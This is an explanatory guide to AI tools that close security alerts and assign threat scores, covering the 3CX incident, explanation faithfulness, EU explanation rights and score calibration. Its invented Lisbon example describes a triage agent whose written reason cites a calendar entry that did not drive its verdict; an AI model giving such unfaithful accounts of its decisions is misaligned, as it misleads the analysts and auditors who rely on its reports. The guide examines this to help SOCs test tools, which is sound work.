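# Explanations from AI security tools for closed alerts and threat scores

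## Alerts, threat scores and automatic closure

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks. Most of its work starts with an alert, a notice from a detection system that some activity matches a rule or looks unusual. Detection systems raise far more alerts than a team can read carefully, so analysts triage them by making a quick first decision on each one. They either close the alert, which marks it as needing no further work, or escalate it to someone who will investigate. Software has long helped by giving alerts a threat score, a number that ranks or estimates the danger. More recently, language models have begun to close alerts themselves and give a written reason.

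People were closing alerts for sensible-sounding reasons long before that, and in March 2023 they closed alerts about a real attack. 3CX makes a desktop telephone app used by more than 600,000 organisations, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a financial trading program, on a personal computer. The download came from the maker's website and carried a valid digital signature, but it contained malware. The incident-response firm Mandiant later reconstructed what followed, and 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* gives its findings. The attackers, whom Mandiant ties to North Korea, stole the employee's work credentials and entered the company's network. They eventually reached the machines on which 3CX builds its Windows and macOS apps, and 3CX then shipped their malware to its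 customers.

SentinelOne (2023), whose software protects individual computers, began to see a spike in detections of the app on 22 March. The software blocked and quarantined the installers by default. That day a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other antivirus products were raising the same alert, and pasted in the reasons listed in the alert, which included shellcode (code that attackers run after breaking in) and code injection into another program's memory. Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that users soon decided the alert was a false positive and created exceptions so that the app could run. Six days into the thread, a 3CX support employee suggested that customers contact SentinelOne about the alert.

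In an interview for CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said that security products flagged internet telephone apps quite often and that "we didn't take it that seriously". His team uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that runs a file past many antivirus engines, and none of them flagged it. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces an email in which Galea said the team checked again a few days later and got the same result. On 29 March the security firm CrowdStrike reported the attack, and SentinelOne published its own findings. 3CX then apologised to its customers and told them to use the web version instead. In *Supply Chain Attack Against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to hunt for traces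 of the malware.

So people read the alert, checked it and dismissed it because VirusTotal had come back clean. That result had little bearing on what the app was doing, because VirusTotal's engines mostly assess files, whereas SentinelOne's behavioural detections were based on what the program did when it ran. No AI closed these alerts, but an AI tool that closes alerts can draw on the same evidence (a clean reputation check, a valid signature, a history of similar false alarms) and produce a more fluent explanation than a forum thread.

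### The path of one alert

Suppose one of those customers has an ordinary SOC, and follow the alert from a single laptop.

An alert starts as a log record. A monitoring program on the laptop logs that 3CXDesktopApp.exe has put code into another program's memory. The record includes the time, the user, the file's location and its hash (a fingerprint of its contents), but nothing that marks the event as an attack.

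A detection rule or a trained model then turns some records into alerts. A rule is a written condition that raises an alert when it is met. Much of the SOC's later workload depends on how its rules are written. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules cause significantly more needless work when they match a proxy for an attack, when nothing limits how often they fire, or when they lump failed attacks together with successful ones. Broad rules also create more work, but SOCs accept this because a broad rule may catch variants that a narrow one would miss.

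The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), the searchable store where a SOC collects logs and alerts from all its sources. An analyst can search it for what else the laptop did that morning and for other machines with the same alert. Large companies' SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports that Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of research on AI tools for this work.

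Next the alert may get a threat score. Ndichu and colleagues list the usual factors, which include the severity of the alert, the importance of the machine, the user's normal behaviour, matches with known malicious files or addresses, and any cluster of recent alerts. For the 3CX alert, the code injection would have raised the score, but the publisher's good reputation and the fact that no engine on VirusTotal flagged the file would have lowered it. Some SOCs add up the scores for each machine or user and show an analyst nothing until the total crosses a threshold. In those SOCs, a low score can have much the same effect as closing the alert.

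Junior analysts, known as tier 1, then triage the alerts. Tier 2 investigates the alerts they escalate, and the ones they close go no further. Tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats that nobody has noticed yet.

### Why most alerts are harmless

The term "false positive" covers two kinds of alert, and the difference matters for closure. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who distinguished false alarms from what they called benign triggers. In a false alarm, no security-related event happened, while in a benign trigger the rule fires correctly on legitimate activity, such as an alert about a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. The practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

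Some products, such as Microsoft Defender, let analysts who close an alert classify it as expected activity or as a false positive. Expected activity includes security tests and odd behaviour by trusted apps. Microsoft advises that alerts about expected activity can still help to catch real threats, while analysts generally don't want to see a false positive again.

A benign trigger and an attack can produce the same alert. The difference is a fact about the organisation, such as that an administrator had scheduled a test or someone had approved the old Java version. Without this information, the person or tool closing the alert has to guess which it was.

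The best figures on how alerts divide come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They compared 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre, dated 2018 to 2022, with the centre's forensic reports on successful attacks. The SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of the 115 million alerts, 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and about 0.01% were connected to successful attacks.

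The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so they can't represent every SOC, and they are now more than four years old. They also leave out alerts from software on individual computers, the kind that detected the 3CX attack, so the daily count is a lower bound for this SOC. Not every attack raises an alert. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

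Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless alerts. If 10 of 100,000 daily alerts belong to a successful attack, a detector that correctly judges 99% of attack alerts and 99% of harmless ones will flag about 10 attack alerts and 1,000 harmless ones. This is the base-rate problem, a long-standing criticism of intrusion detection. The rarity of attacks also makes accuracy a misleading measure of a tool that closes alerts. A tool that closed all 100,000 would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss all 10 attack alerts.

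### Three kinds of tool

A scoring model takes the features of an alert and returns a number. Collections of decision trees are a common choice because they train quickly and handle noisy tabular data well. A SOC can use the number to sort its queue, or it can set a cut-off and suppress every alert below it. Ndichu and colleagues treat suppression as an optimisation problem. The aim is to minimise the false-negative rate, which is the probability that the filter suppresses a given malicious alert, while keeping the overall share of suppressed alerts above a target. They give under 2% as a typical false-negative rate for production systems. At 2%, a filter that receives 10 attack alerts a day suppresses about one every five days.

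Ranking systems change the order in which analysts review alerts, and grouping systems let them review related alerts together. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the supercomputing centre and used it to attack other machines. Yang and colleagues traced 1,069 alerts about web login attempts to that server, plus about thirty alerts of other kinds connected with the break-in. Analysts would treat all of these as one incident, so software that groups them saves a lot of reading. DeepCASE, a research system from 2022, learns which earlier events give an alert its context and clusters similar sequences. Analysts then label each cluster instead of each event. Its developers reported that this cut workload by about 90%, but each label applies to everything in the cluster, including anything put there by mistake.

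A triage agent is a language model that queries logs and other tools, then closes or escalates the alert. It chooses what to look up as it goes, and it writes a verdict along with a reason in the form a human analyst would use. With a scoring model, explaining a high score takes a separate procedure. A SOC may run all of these tools in sequence, with a filter ahead of the queue and an agent working through the alerts that remain.

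### Products and adoption

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent closes alerts without human involvement. When an employee reports a suspicious email, the report creates an alert and the agent analyses it. If the agent finds a false alarm, it resolves the alert, but if it finds a malicious email, the incident stays open for an analyst. The agent gives its reason in ordinary language and a visual graph, and shows the evidence that Microsoft describes as the basis of the verdict. The agent started with phishing, and Microsoft now also lists cloud and identity alerts among its tasks.

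Such an agent can close a large share of alerts. Microsoft wrote in a blog post about the agent that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails employees report are false positives, which the agent resolves automatically. This is a vendor's figure for one narrow kind of alert, but if it is roughly right, analysts who rely on the agent would see fewer than one in ten of the reported emails.

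Google's Triage and Investigation Agent shows an analyst a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, a summary of how it reached its conclusion, and a timeline of the investigation, according to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. Google's *Agentic Automation* explains that the verdict and confidence score can also feed a playbook, a scripted sequence of responses. A customer could write a playbook that closes any alert the agent marks as a false positive, in which case the customer chooses the closure rule and the agent supplies the input. Google has published the number of alerts the agent has handled and the time it saves but, as TechInformed pointed out, no false-positive rates.

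Good adoption figures are scarce. The research firm Gartner estimated that AI agents for SOCs had reached 1–5% of their market in 2025, according to Dropzone AI, which sells such an agent. That figure is probably too low by now. Academic work doesn't fill the gap, since few of the 87 core studies reviewed by Ndichu and colleagues tested a tool in a working SOC. Automatic closure removes the human from detection and preliminary analysis. In a small survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, conducted before these agents arrived, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that this work needs a human in the loop and that automated systems can't do it alone.

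### Why closure differs from escalation

When a tool wrongly escalates an alert, an analyst opens it, loses some time, sees that it is harmless and closes it. This ordinary workflow doesn't correct a wrong closure, which is the closing of an alert that belonged to a real attack, because the alert leaves the queue. It comes back only if a later alert, a threat hunter, an audit or an outside report draws attention to it. In the 3CX case, an outside report did so a week after the first detections. Customers had also created exceptions, which made matters worse by letting through later copies of the same activity.

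Escalating an alert does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, a detection tool caught the malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis. The team there ignored it, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, but someone with the authority to act had at least received the alarm.

There is also a fair argument for automatic closure, since alerts may otherwise get no decision at all. A team of nine can't study 100,000 alerts a day, and the alerts it never opens get no more scrutiny than those a machine closes. An agent that looks at every alert could well catch attacks that people would have missed. Whether it does depends on its error rate, and wrong closures are the hardest errors to count.

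Wrongly closed alerts are also hard to learn from. Microsoft's agent can adjust to analysts' feedback on email alerts, but analysts can only give feedback on verdicts they look at. If they mostly look at incidents the agent left open, they will correct its false alarms, but it can keep closing alerts about the kinds of attack it has missed before.

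## Decide what must be explained and to whom

Someone who asks why an alert was closed may want to know which parts of the input influenced the model, what evidence shows that the activity was benign, what the tool searched for and didn't find, or what would have changed the verdict. A tool can answer one of these questions well without answering the others, so a SOC should decide which answers it needs before it compares products.

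In an invented example, someone signs in from Lisbon at 07:12 on a Tuesday to the email account of an accountant who works in Lyon. The account has never had a sign-in from Portugal, so a rule raises an alert. Twenty minutes later, a triage agent closes the alert with the reason "Business travel: the user is meeting a client in Lisbon."

| Question | Answer for the Lisbon alert | How to get the answer |
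|---|---|---|
| What in the input moved the model? | The identifier of the accountant's usual laptop. Without it the agent escalates. Removing her calendar entry changes nothing. | Rerun the agent with parts of the input removed |
| What evidence shows the activity was benign? | A booking for a Monday evening flight to Lisbon, and a phone call in which she confirmed the sign-in. | Check records and people outside the model |
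| What did the agent search for and not find? | New email-forwarding rules, new phones registered for login codes, and sign-ins from other countries. It didn't search the file-sharing logs. | Read the log of the agent's queries |
| What would have changed the verdict? | An unfamiliar laptop, or a forwarding rule created after the sign-in. | Rerun the agent with altered input |

The agent's written reason covers only evidence. It mentions the client meeting on the accountant's calendar, but the calendar did not affect the verdict. The agent closes such alerts when the laptop is familiar, and it would do the same for an attacker who had copied the laptop's identifier. An analyst who reads the reason would wrongly assume that the agent closes them when it finds travel plans.

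As with other benign triggers, the evidence that settles this case, the flight booking and the phone call, comes from outside the alert.

"No suspicious activity found" means little unless the tool also lists the sources it searched, the period it covered and any logs that were late or missing. For example, if email logs reach the SIEM an hour late, a search for new forwarding rules twenty minutes after a sign-in will return nothing, whether or not an attacker has created one.

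A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the verdict. This can include factors that influenced the model, as well as facts missing from its input, such as a forwarding rule. Analysts can act on this kind of explanation because if they learn that a forwarding rule would have led to escalation, they can look for one.

### Faithful, plausible and true

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which tends to produce convincing output that isn't guaranteed to describe the model's decision.

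Neither property concerns what happened on the network, so a SOC needs a third. An explanation is true of the events if it correctly describes what caused the activity. Any of the three can occur without the other two, as these variations on the Lisbon alert show:

- Only faithful: the reason reads "normal start to the working day, 07:12 on a Tuesday". The time of day really did decide the verdict, but few analysts would accept it as grounds for closure, and the sign-in was an attacker's.
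- Only plausible: the reason reads "business travel" and cites the calendar. An analyst finds this convincing. But the laptop's identifier decided the verdict, the accountant had cancelled her trip, and an attacker had copied the identifier.
- Only true: the reason reads "the user is still in Lyon, and her phone's travel SIM routes her traffic through Portugal". This is what happened, but the agent had no evidence for it and closed the alert because of the laptop. To an analyst it sounds like an excuse.

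An explanation can also be plausible and faithful but lack the property that matters most, correctness. In the 3CX case, the clean VirusTotal result was a plausible reason for dismissing the alerts, and probably faithful to how people decided, but it was wrong about the app.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An analyst reading a well-written reason for closing an alert is in much the same position, and has less time than a judge to question it.

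Users can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They add that better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because the highlights look sensible only when the output is right, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

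They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input where it departs from the model. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task and kind of input. A SOC might find that a tool's explanations are dependable for sign-in alerts but poor for malware, and could then rely on them only for sign-ins.

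### NIST's four principles

The US standards agency NIST has its own list of requirements. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should:

1. supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
2. make them understandable to the people they are for (meaningful);
3. correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy);
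4. operate only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness. NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes it from decision accuracy, which is whether the verdict was right, so a tool can close the right alerts and still misdescribe why. None of the four principles directly requires an explanation to describe the events correctly, so a tool could in principle satisfy them all and still misstate who signed in from Lisbon.

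The principle of knowledge limits matters most for automatic closure. Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with software that identifies birds. The software should report that it can't find a bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species when given a blurred picture of a bird. Both situations occur in a SOC. An agent designed for phishing reports may receive an alert about a cloud server, which is outside its domain, or a sign-in alert when the identity logs are missing.

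A tool that can only answer "benign" or "malicious" can't report either problem. It needs a third answer, "can't tell", which sends the alert to a person. The 2021 report found little work on evaluating knowledge limits and left the subject out of its review of evaluation methods. But a buyer can run a simple check by removing a log source from a set of test alerts and counting how many the tool still closes.

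### Models that people can read

Faithfulness is easiest to ensure when people can read the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers think interpretable models must be less accurate, while Rudin replies that in many cases they need not be. The usual examples of interpretable models are small decision trees, short lists of rules and regression models. These need no separate explanation because a reader can follow an input through the model to its output.

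A readable model for the Lisbon alert might be a single rule that closes the alert if the laptop is familiar, a travel booking matches the country and no new forwarding rule exists, and escalates it otherwise. Anyone can see which facts led to closure and which would have prevented it. Rudin's position also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the opaque model, usually the vendor in a SOC.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that Rudin's distinction is common but caution that someone has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable." Their example is attention, a set of numbers inside many language models that indicate how heavily the model weights each word. Researchers treated attention as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether it was faithful.

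Another objection is that a short list of rules can't use some security data directly. A sign-in has a few dozen fields that people understand, but a program file is a long string of bytes, and emails and commands are free text. Someone must first turn such data into meaningful features, and attackers can change their code and wording to get around those features. Size is also a problem, because people can read one small decision tree but not the hundreds that a typical scoring model combines. A triage agent is harder still to understand, since its language model may have billions of parameters and it chooses its own searches.

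Security data often rules out a readable model for the whole job, but the decision to close an alert can still be readable. An agent can read the email and collect the facts, and a short list of rules can then decide whether those facts permit closure. The agent may get the facts wrong, but an analyst can check them against the original records. People would have to handle the alerts that the rules don't anticipate. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for frequent, simple alerts such as sign-ins, and a vendor who disagrees should be able to show how much worse the rules perform.

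### How well analysts explain their own verdicts

Before demanding explanations from machines, it makes sense to ask how well human analysts explain their own decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) searched 257 documents for an earlier study of this question with practising analysts. They found only one that came close, with four participants, so they ran their own study in a SOC in German-speaking Europe.

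In April 2025, twelve full-time analysts each had 30 minutes to work through six cases drawn from real alerts in their own SOC, using their normal tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why. Three reviewers then judged the explanations against the known cause of each alert. Answers such as "everything is normal" didn't count, because they would fit any false alarm.

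Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, but only 22 combined a correct verdict with a correct explanation. In 35 the verdict was right and the explanation was wrong or vague, and in three the verdict was right and there was no explanation. The other 12 verdicts were wrong or missing. (The paper's abstract puts correct explanations at 39%, which fits 22 of the 57 correct decisions that came with an explanation.)

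How well analysts explained their judgements varied widely between cases. All 12 recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, because the company's list of its machines identified the scanner. Eleven correctly judged some traffic from software developers to be harmless, but only one could explain that a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some participants confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who explained well. The best performers compared several log fields with the list of machines, while one confident analyst finished in 18 minutes without looking at the detailed fields.

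The study tested whether these explanations were accurate about the alert. It can't show whether they accurately described the analysts' own thinking, but other research suggests that people do poorly at that too. In the psychological experiments that Phillips and colleagues review, people gave reasons for choices they had never made and misreported which facial features they had used to identify someone.

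The study covered one SOC and six selected cases, so it can't establish a rate for analysts in general. Participants worked alone with about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues accept that some may have known the cause but explained it badly. The paper's main table lists one case, some Windows connection checks, as a false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. The count of 60 correct verdicts is therefore slightly uncertain.

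Even so, the study suggests that it would be unreasonable for a SOC to reject every tool that can't state the true cause of every alert, because the analysts in the study failed to do so in most of their decisions. A fairer test would give the tool and the analysts the same alerts and score verdicts separately from explanations.

A tool that beats 22 out of 72 isn't necessarily good enough. A flaw in a model can recur in every similar alert at every customer, while an analyst's misunderstanding affects only the alerts that analyst handles. Testers can also rerun a model with one fact changed, which they can't do with a person's memory of a decision, so it is reasonable to expect better evidence of faithfulness from a model than from an analyst.

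Old closure notes may also be poor training examples for a tool that writes reasons. If a SOC's notes resemble these answers, more than half of the correct verdicts will come with a wrong, vague or missing explanation. A model trained on them could learn to write the kind of reason that analysts accept, but not learn what caused the alerts.

### What the analyst, the auditor and the person scored need

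An analyst with a few minutes per alert mainly needs to know whether the tool's account of events is true. The evidence should come first, with links to the original records, followed by the searches that found nothing and the sources the tool couldn't reach. Knowing what would have changed the verdict also helps, because it suggests what to check next. A ranking of the features that influenced the model is less useful here, unless it shows that the verdict depended on something irrelevant. Whether any of this improves analysts' decisions must be measured separately.

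An auditor asks whether the SOC can rely on the tool across thousands of alerts, so faithfulness matters more. To check the written reason for a single closure, the auditor needs the input as it stood at the time, the model's version and instructions, and every query it ran, with the results. If the SOC hasn't kept these records, nobody can rerun the decision or find out whether an empty search result came from a missing log.

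Follow-up questions cannot replace those records. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation, but language models now do this routinely. When an auditor asks an agent why it closed an alert last month, the agent generates a new explanation after the event, which needs the same checks as the original reason.

The person scored may be an employee whose account has produced several alerts. She needs to know which data about her the system used, how they affected the result and what would have changed it, in language that someone outside security can understand. She also needs a way to correct mistakes, such as a colleague's sign-in recorded under her name. Her employer may worry that a detailed answer would teach a dishonest employee how to avoid detection. Phillips and colleagues recognise that an explanation giving real insight into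 a system can also expose its weaknesses.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

Most closed alerts have no consequences for the person whose account triggered them. But if the accountant's sign-ins add up to a high risk score, her employer might suspend or dismiss her because of it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may then give her a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers at least decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Article 22). Firing someone automatically because of a score would very likely qualify, but locking an account that the helpdesk reopens in ten minutes probably wouldn't.

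In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the facts.

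The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In effect, the law requires the explanation to be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. Nor does a system's complexity excuse the company from explaining. The judges suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. For a security score, this is the counterfactual answer from the Lisbon alert.

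Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. An employer or vendor who treats detection logic as a trade secret should therefore expect to defend that claim case by case.

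The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out a person's right to ask the organisation using a system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right could therefore help an employee whose manager used a risk score to make the final decision. The request goes to the employer, who should have a contract that requires the vendor to supply the necessary information.

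This right covers only decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that Article 86 matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

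*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that Annex III covers only specified uses of AI in employment. In the Act as adopted in 2024, those uses include monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. A tool that scores sign-ins to find intruders probably isn't covered, but a tool intended to rate employees as insider threats could well be if its results feed into disciplinary decisions.

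It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the general application date of 2 August 2026 still stands, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

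The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors update security products constantly, so an employee's right to an explanation could depend on whether a new model inside an old product counts as a significant change. An employer that already bases staff decisions on threat scores would do better to prepare explanations that meet the GDPR standard, which applies now.

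## Find out what the threat score measures

An employer can't explain a threat score to the accountant without knowing what it measures. A score of 80 might mean that her alert is near the top of the queue, that there is an 80% chance of an attack, that an attack would do a lot of damage, or that a language model generated 80% as the confidence figure for its own answer. Labels such as "risk" and "confidence" don't make clear which meaning applies. To find out, it helps to ask what a SOC would have to count to show that the score was wrong.

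### Four kinds of score

Microsoft Defender gives each incident (a group of related alerts) a priority score from 0 to 100. Microsoft lists severity as only one of the inputs. The score ranks incidents, so one scored 80 should be opened before one scored 60, but an 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of an attack. A SOC can test the ranking by counting how often serious incidents ranked below harmless ones. A ranking suits a team that has time for 20 incidents a day and wants the 20 with the highest priority. It is a much weaker reason to close the rest, because on a day with many attacks the twenty-first incident may also be one.

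The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a probability, but it scores software vulnerabilities, not alerts. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes the score as a daily estimate of the chance that someone will observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days. Anyone can test this by taking the vulnerabilities that scored 0.1 on a given day, waiting 30 days and checking whether attackers exploited about a tenth of them. EPSS also gives a percentile, which ranks each vulnerability against the others. Attackers exploit few vulnerabilities, so one with a 10% probability can have a very high percentile. If a dashboard shows only the percentile, readers could mistake it for the probability and greatly overestimate the risk.

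A vendor may test its probabilities only on how well they rank threats. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) compares the latest version of EPSS with the previous one on a measure of how well each ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. The new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514, while random guessing would score about 0.025. This is good evidence that the new version ranks vulnerabilities better, but it doesn't show whether about 10% of the vulnerabilities given a 10% probability are exploited.

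The best-known severity rating is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The US health agency CMS quotes similar advice from FIRST, the body that publishes CVSS. A flaw that would give an attacker full control of a server can get a very high rating even if nobody has tried to exploit it. A reviewer can only check whether the person who assigned the rating followed the definitions, because counting attacks can't show that it is wrong.

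Google gives customers an example playbook for handling an alert that the triage agent judges to be a false positive. The playbook closes the alert if the agent's stated confidence is high, and sends it to an analyst if the confidence is medium or low. The natural test of that confidence rating is to count how many of the high-confidence verdicts were right.

Readers also need to know what the agent is confident about. In its announcement of the agent, Google defines a "false positive" as an alert without substantial evidence to support further review. An agent could reach that verdict with high confidence because it found proof of a business trip, or because the logs that would have shown an attack were missing. Its investigation may also have been brief, since Google's agent stops at the first stage if the alert's details suggest low risk.

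"Confidence" can describe the rule that produced an alert rather than the alert itself. In Splunk's security product, a rule has low confidence if its scope is wide and it may pick up harmless activity. Every alert from that rule would get the same label, however strong the evidence for that alert.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A threat score is calibrated if it matches how often alerts turn out to be attacks, so that about 80% of the alerts scored 0.8 are attacks. A tool can rank alerts well without being calibrated. If a vendor halved every score in a calibrated system, the queue would stay in the same order but the probabilities would be too low. Conversely, a tool that gave every alert the SOC's overall attack rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help analysts choose between alerts.

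The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far probabilities fall from outcomes. It is the average, over all alerts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for anything harmless). A stated probability of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the total before averaging if the alert was an attack and 0.64 if it was harmless. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A tool that gives every alert a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so a tool that scores 0.25 has done no better than one that ignores its input.

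When attacks are rare, though, a Brier score of 0.25 is far too easy to beat. If 10 of 100,000 alerts are attacks, a tool that gives every alert a probability of zero scores 0.0001. Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. A fairer comparison is with a tool that gives every alert a probability equal to the true share of attacks. If that share is b, the tool scores b × (1 − b), which is 0.09 when 10% of alerts are attacks and about 0.01 when 1% are. A vendor who quotes a Brier score should therefore also give the share of attacks in the test data.

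The Brier score also combines calibration with the ability to separate attacks from harmless alerts. To measure calibration alone, a SOC can group past alerts by score and compare each group's average score with its share of real attacks. The comparison is hardest for low scores, because a SOC rarely learns which of the alerts it closed were attacks. Even if a score of 0.001 is right, the SOC would have to investigate a thousand such alerts to find one attack on average.

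### From a probability to a decision

A SOC can use a calibrated probability to work out where to set its cut-off for escalating alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies a standard result from decision theory. Suppose that wrongly closing an attack is k times as bad as investigating a harmless alert. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected loss is p × k for closing it and 1 − p for escalating it. Escalating has the lower expected loss once p is above 1 / (k + 1). If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 0.09. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

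Chowdhury and Tanvir tried this on a public dataset of labelled network traffic, using two common kinds of model, logistic regression and random forest. They compared raw scores at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 with calibrated scores at a cut-off of 0.09.

| Score and cut-off | Logistic regression: attacks closed | Logistic regression: harmless alerts escalated | Random forest: attacks closed | Random forest: harmless alerts escalated |
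|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated, 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The improvement in the bottom row may not be due to calibration, because Chowdhury and Tanvir changed the cut-off at the same time. Raw scores with a cut-off of 0.09 would also have closed fewer attacks, but they didn't report that comparison. They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, which can't have made a difference because every alert in that range is already above 0.09.

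No analysts took part either. The paper uses a 0.7 cut-off to represent people who trust raw confidence too much, and its claim that misleading confidence displays cause more missed attacks depends on that assumption. Even if the assumption is right, the results clearly support the claim only for logistic regression. With the random forest, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 added just 109 missed attacks, and the total cost fell slightly.

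The formula is sound, and it shows how accurate a real SOC's scores would need to be. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the formula means closing an alert that has a one-in-twenty chance of being an attack. Few organisations would accept that if the attack might end in ransomware. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, the cut-off drops to about 0.0001, so the score has to be accurate at very low values, which are the hardest to check.

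### A score that anyone can recompute

You can calculate some scores by hand. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests several ways of combining weak signals, including an established rule called noisy-OR. Each account or device starts with a risk r of zero. When a signal of weight w arrives, the new risk is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

If a sign-in from a new country has a weight of 0.4 and a new forwarding rule has a weight of 0.5, the sign-in raises the risk of the accountant's email account from 0 to 0.4. The forwarding rule then raises it to 1 − (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.7. Canale's system raises an alert for an account with two different signals when its risk reaches 0.7, so this account just qualifies.

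The arithmetic can naturally be read as a probability calculation if the signals are independent. If the sign-in had a 40% chance of coming from an attack and the forwarding rule a 50% chance, the chance that neither did would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. But signals on one account often aren't independent. A business trip can produce a new country, a new network and an unusual hour, and the arithmetic would count this one harmless cause three times.

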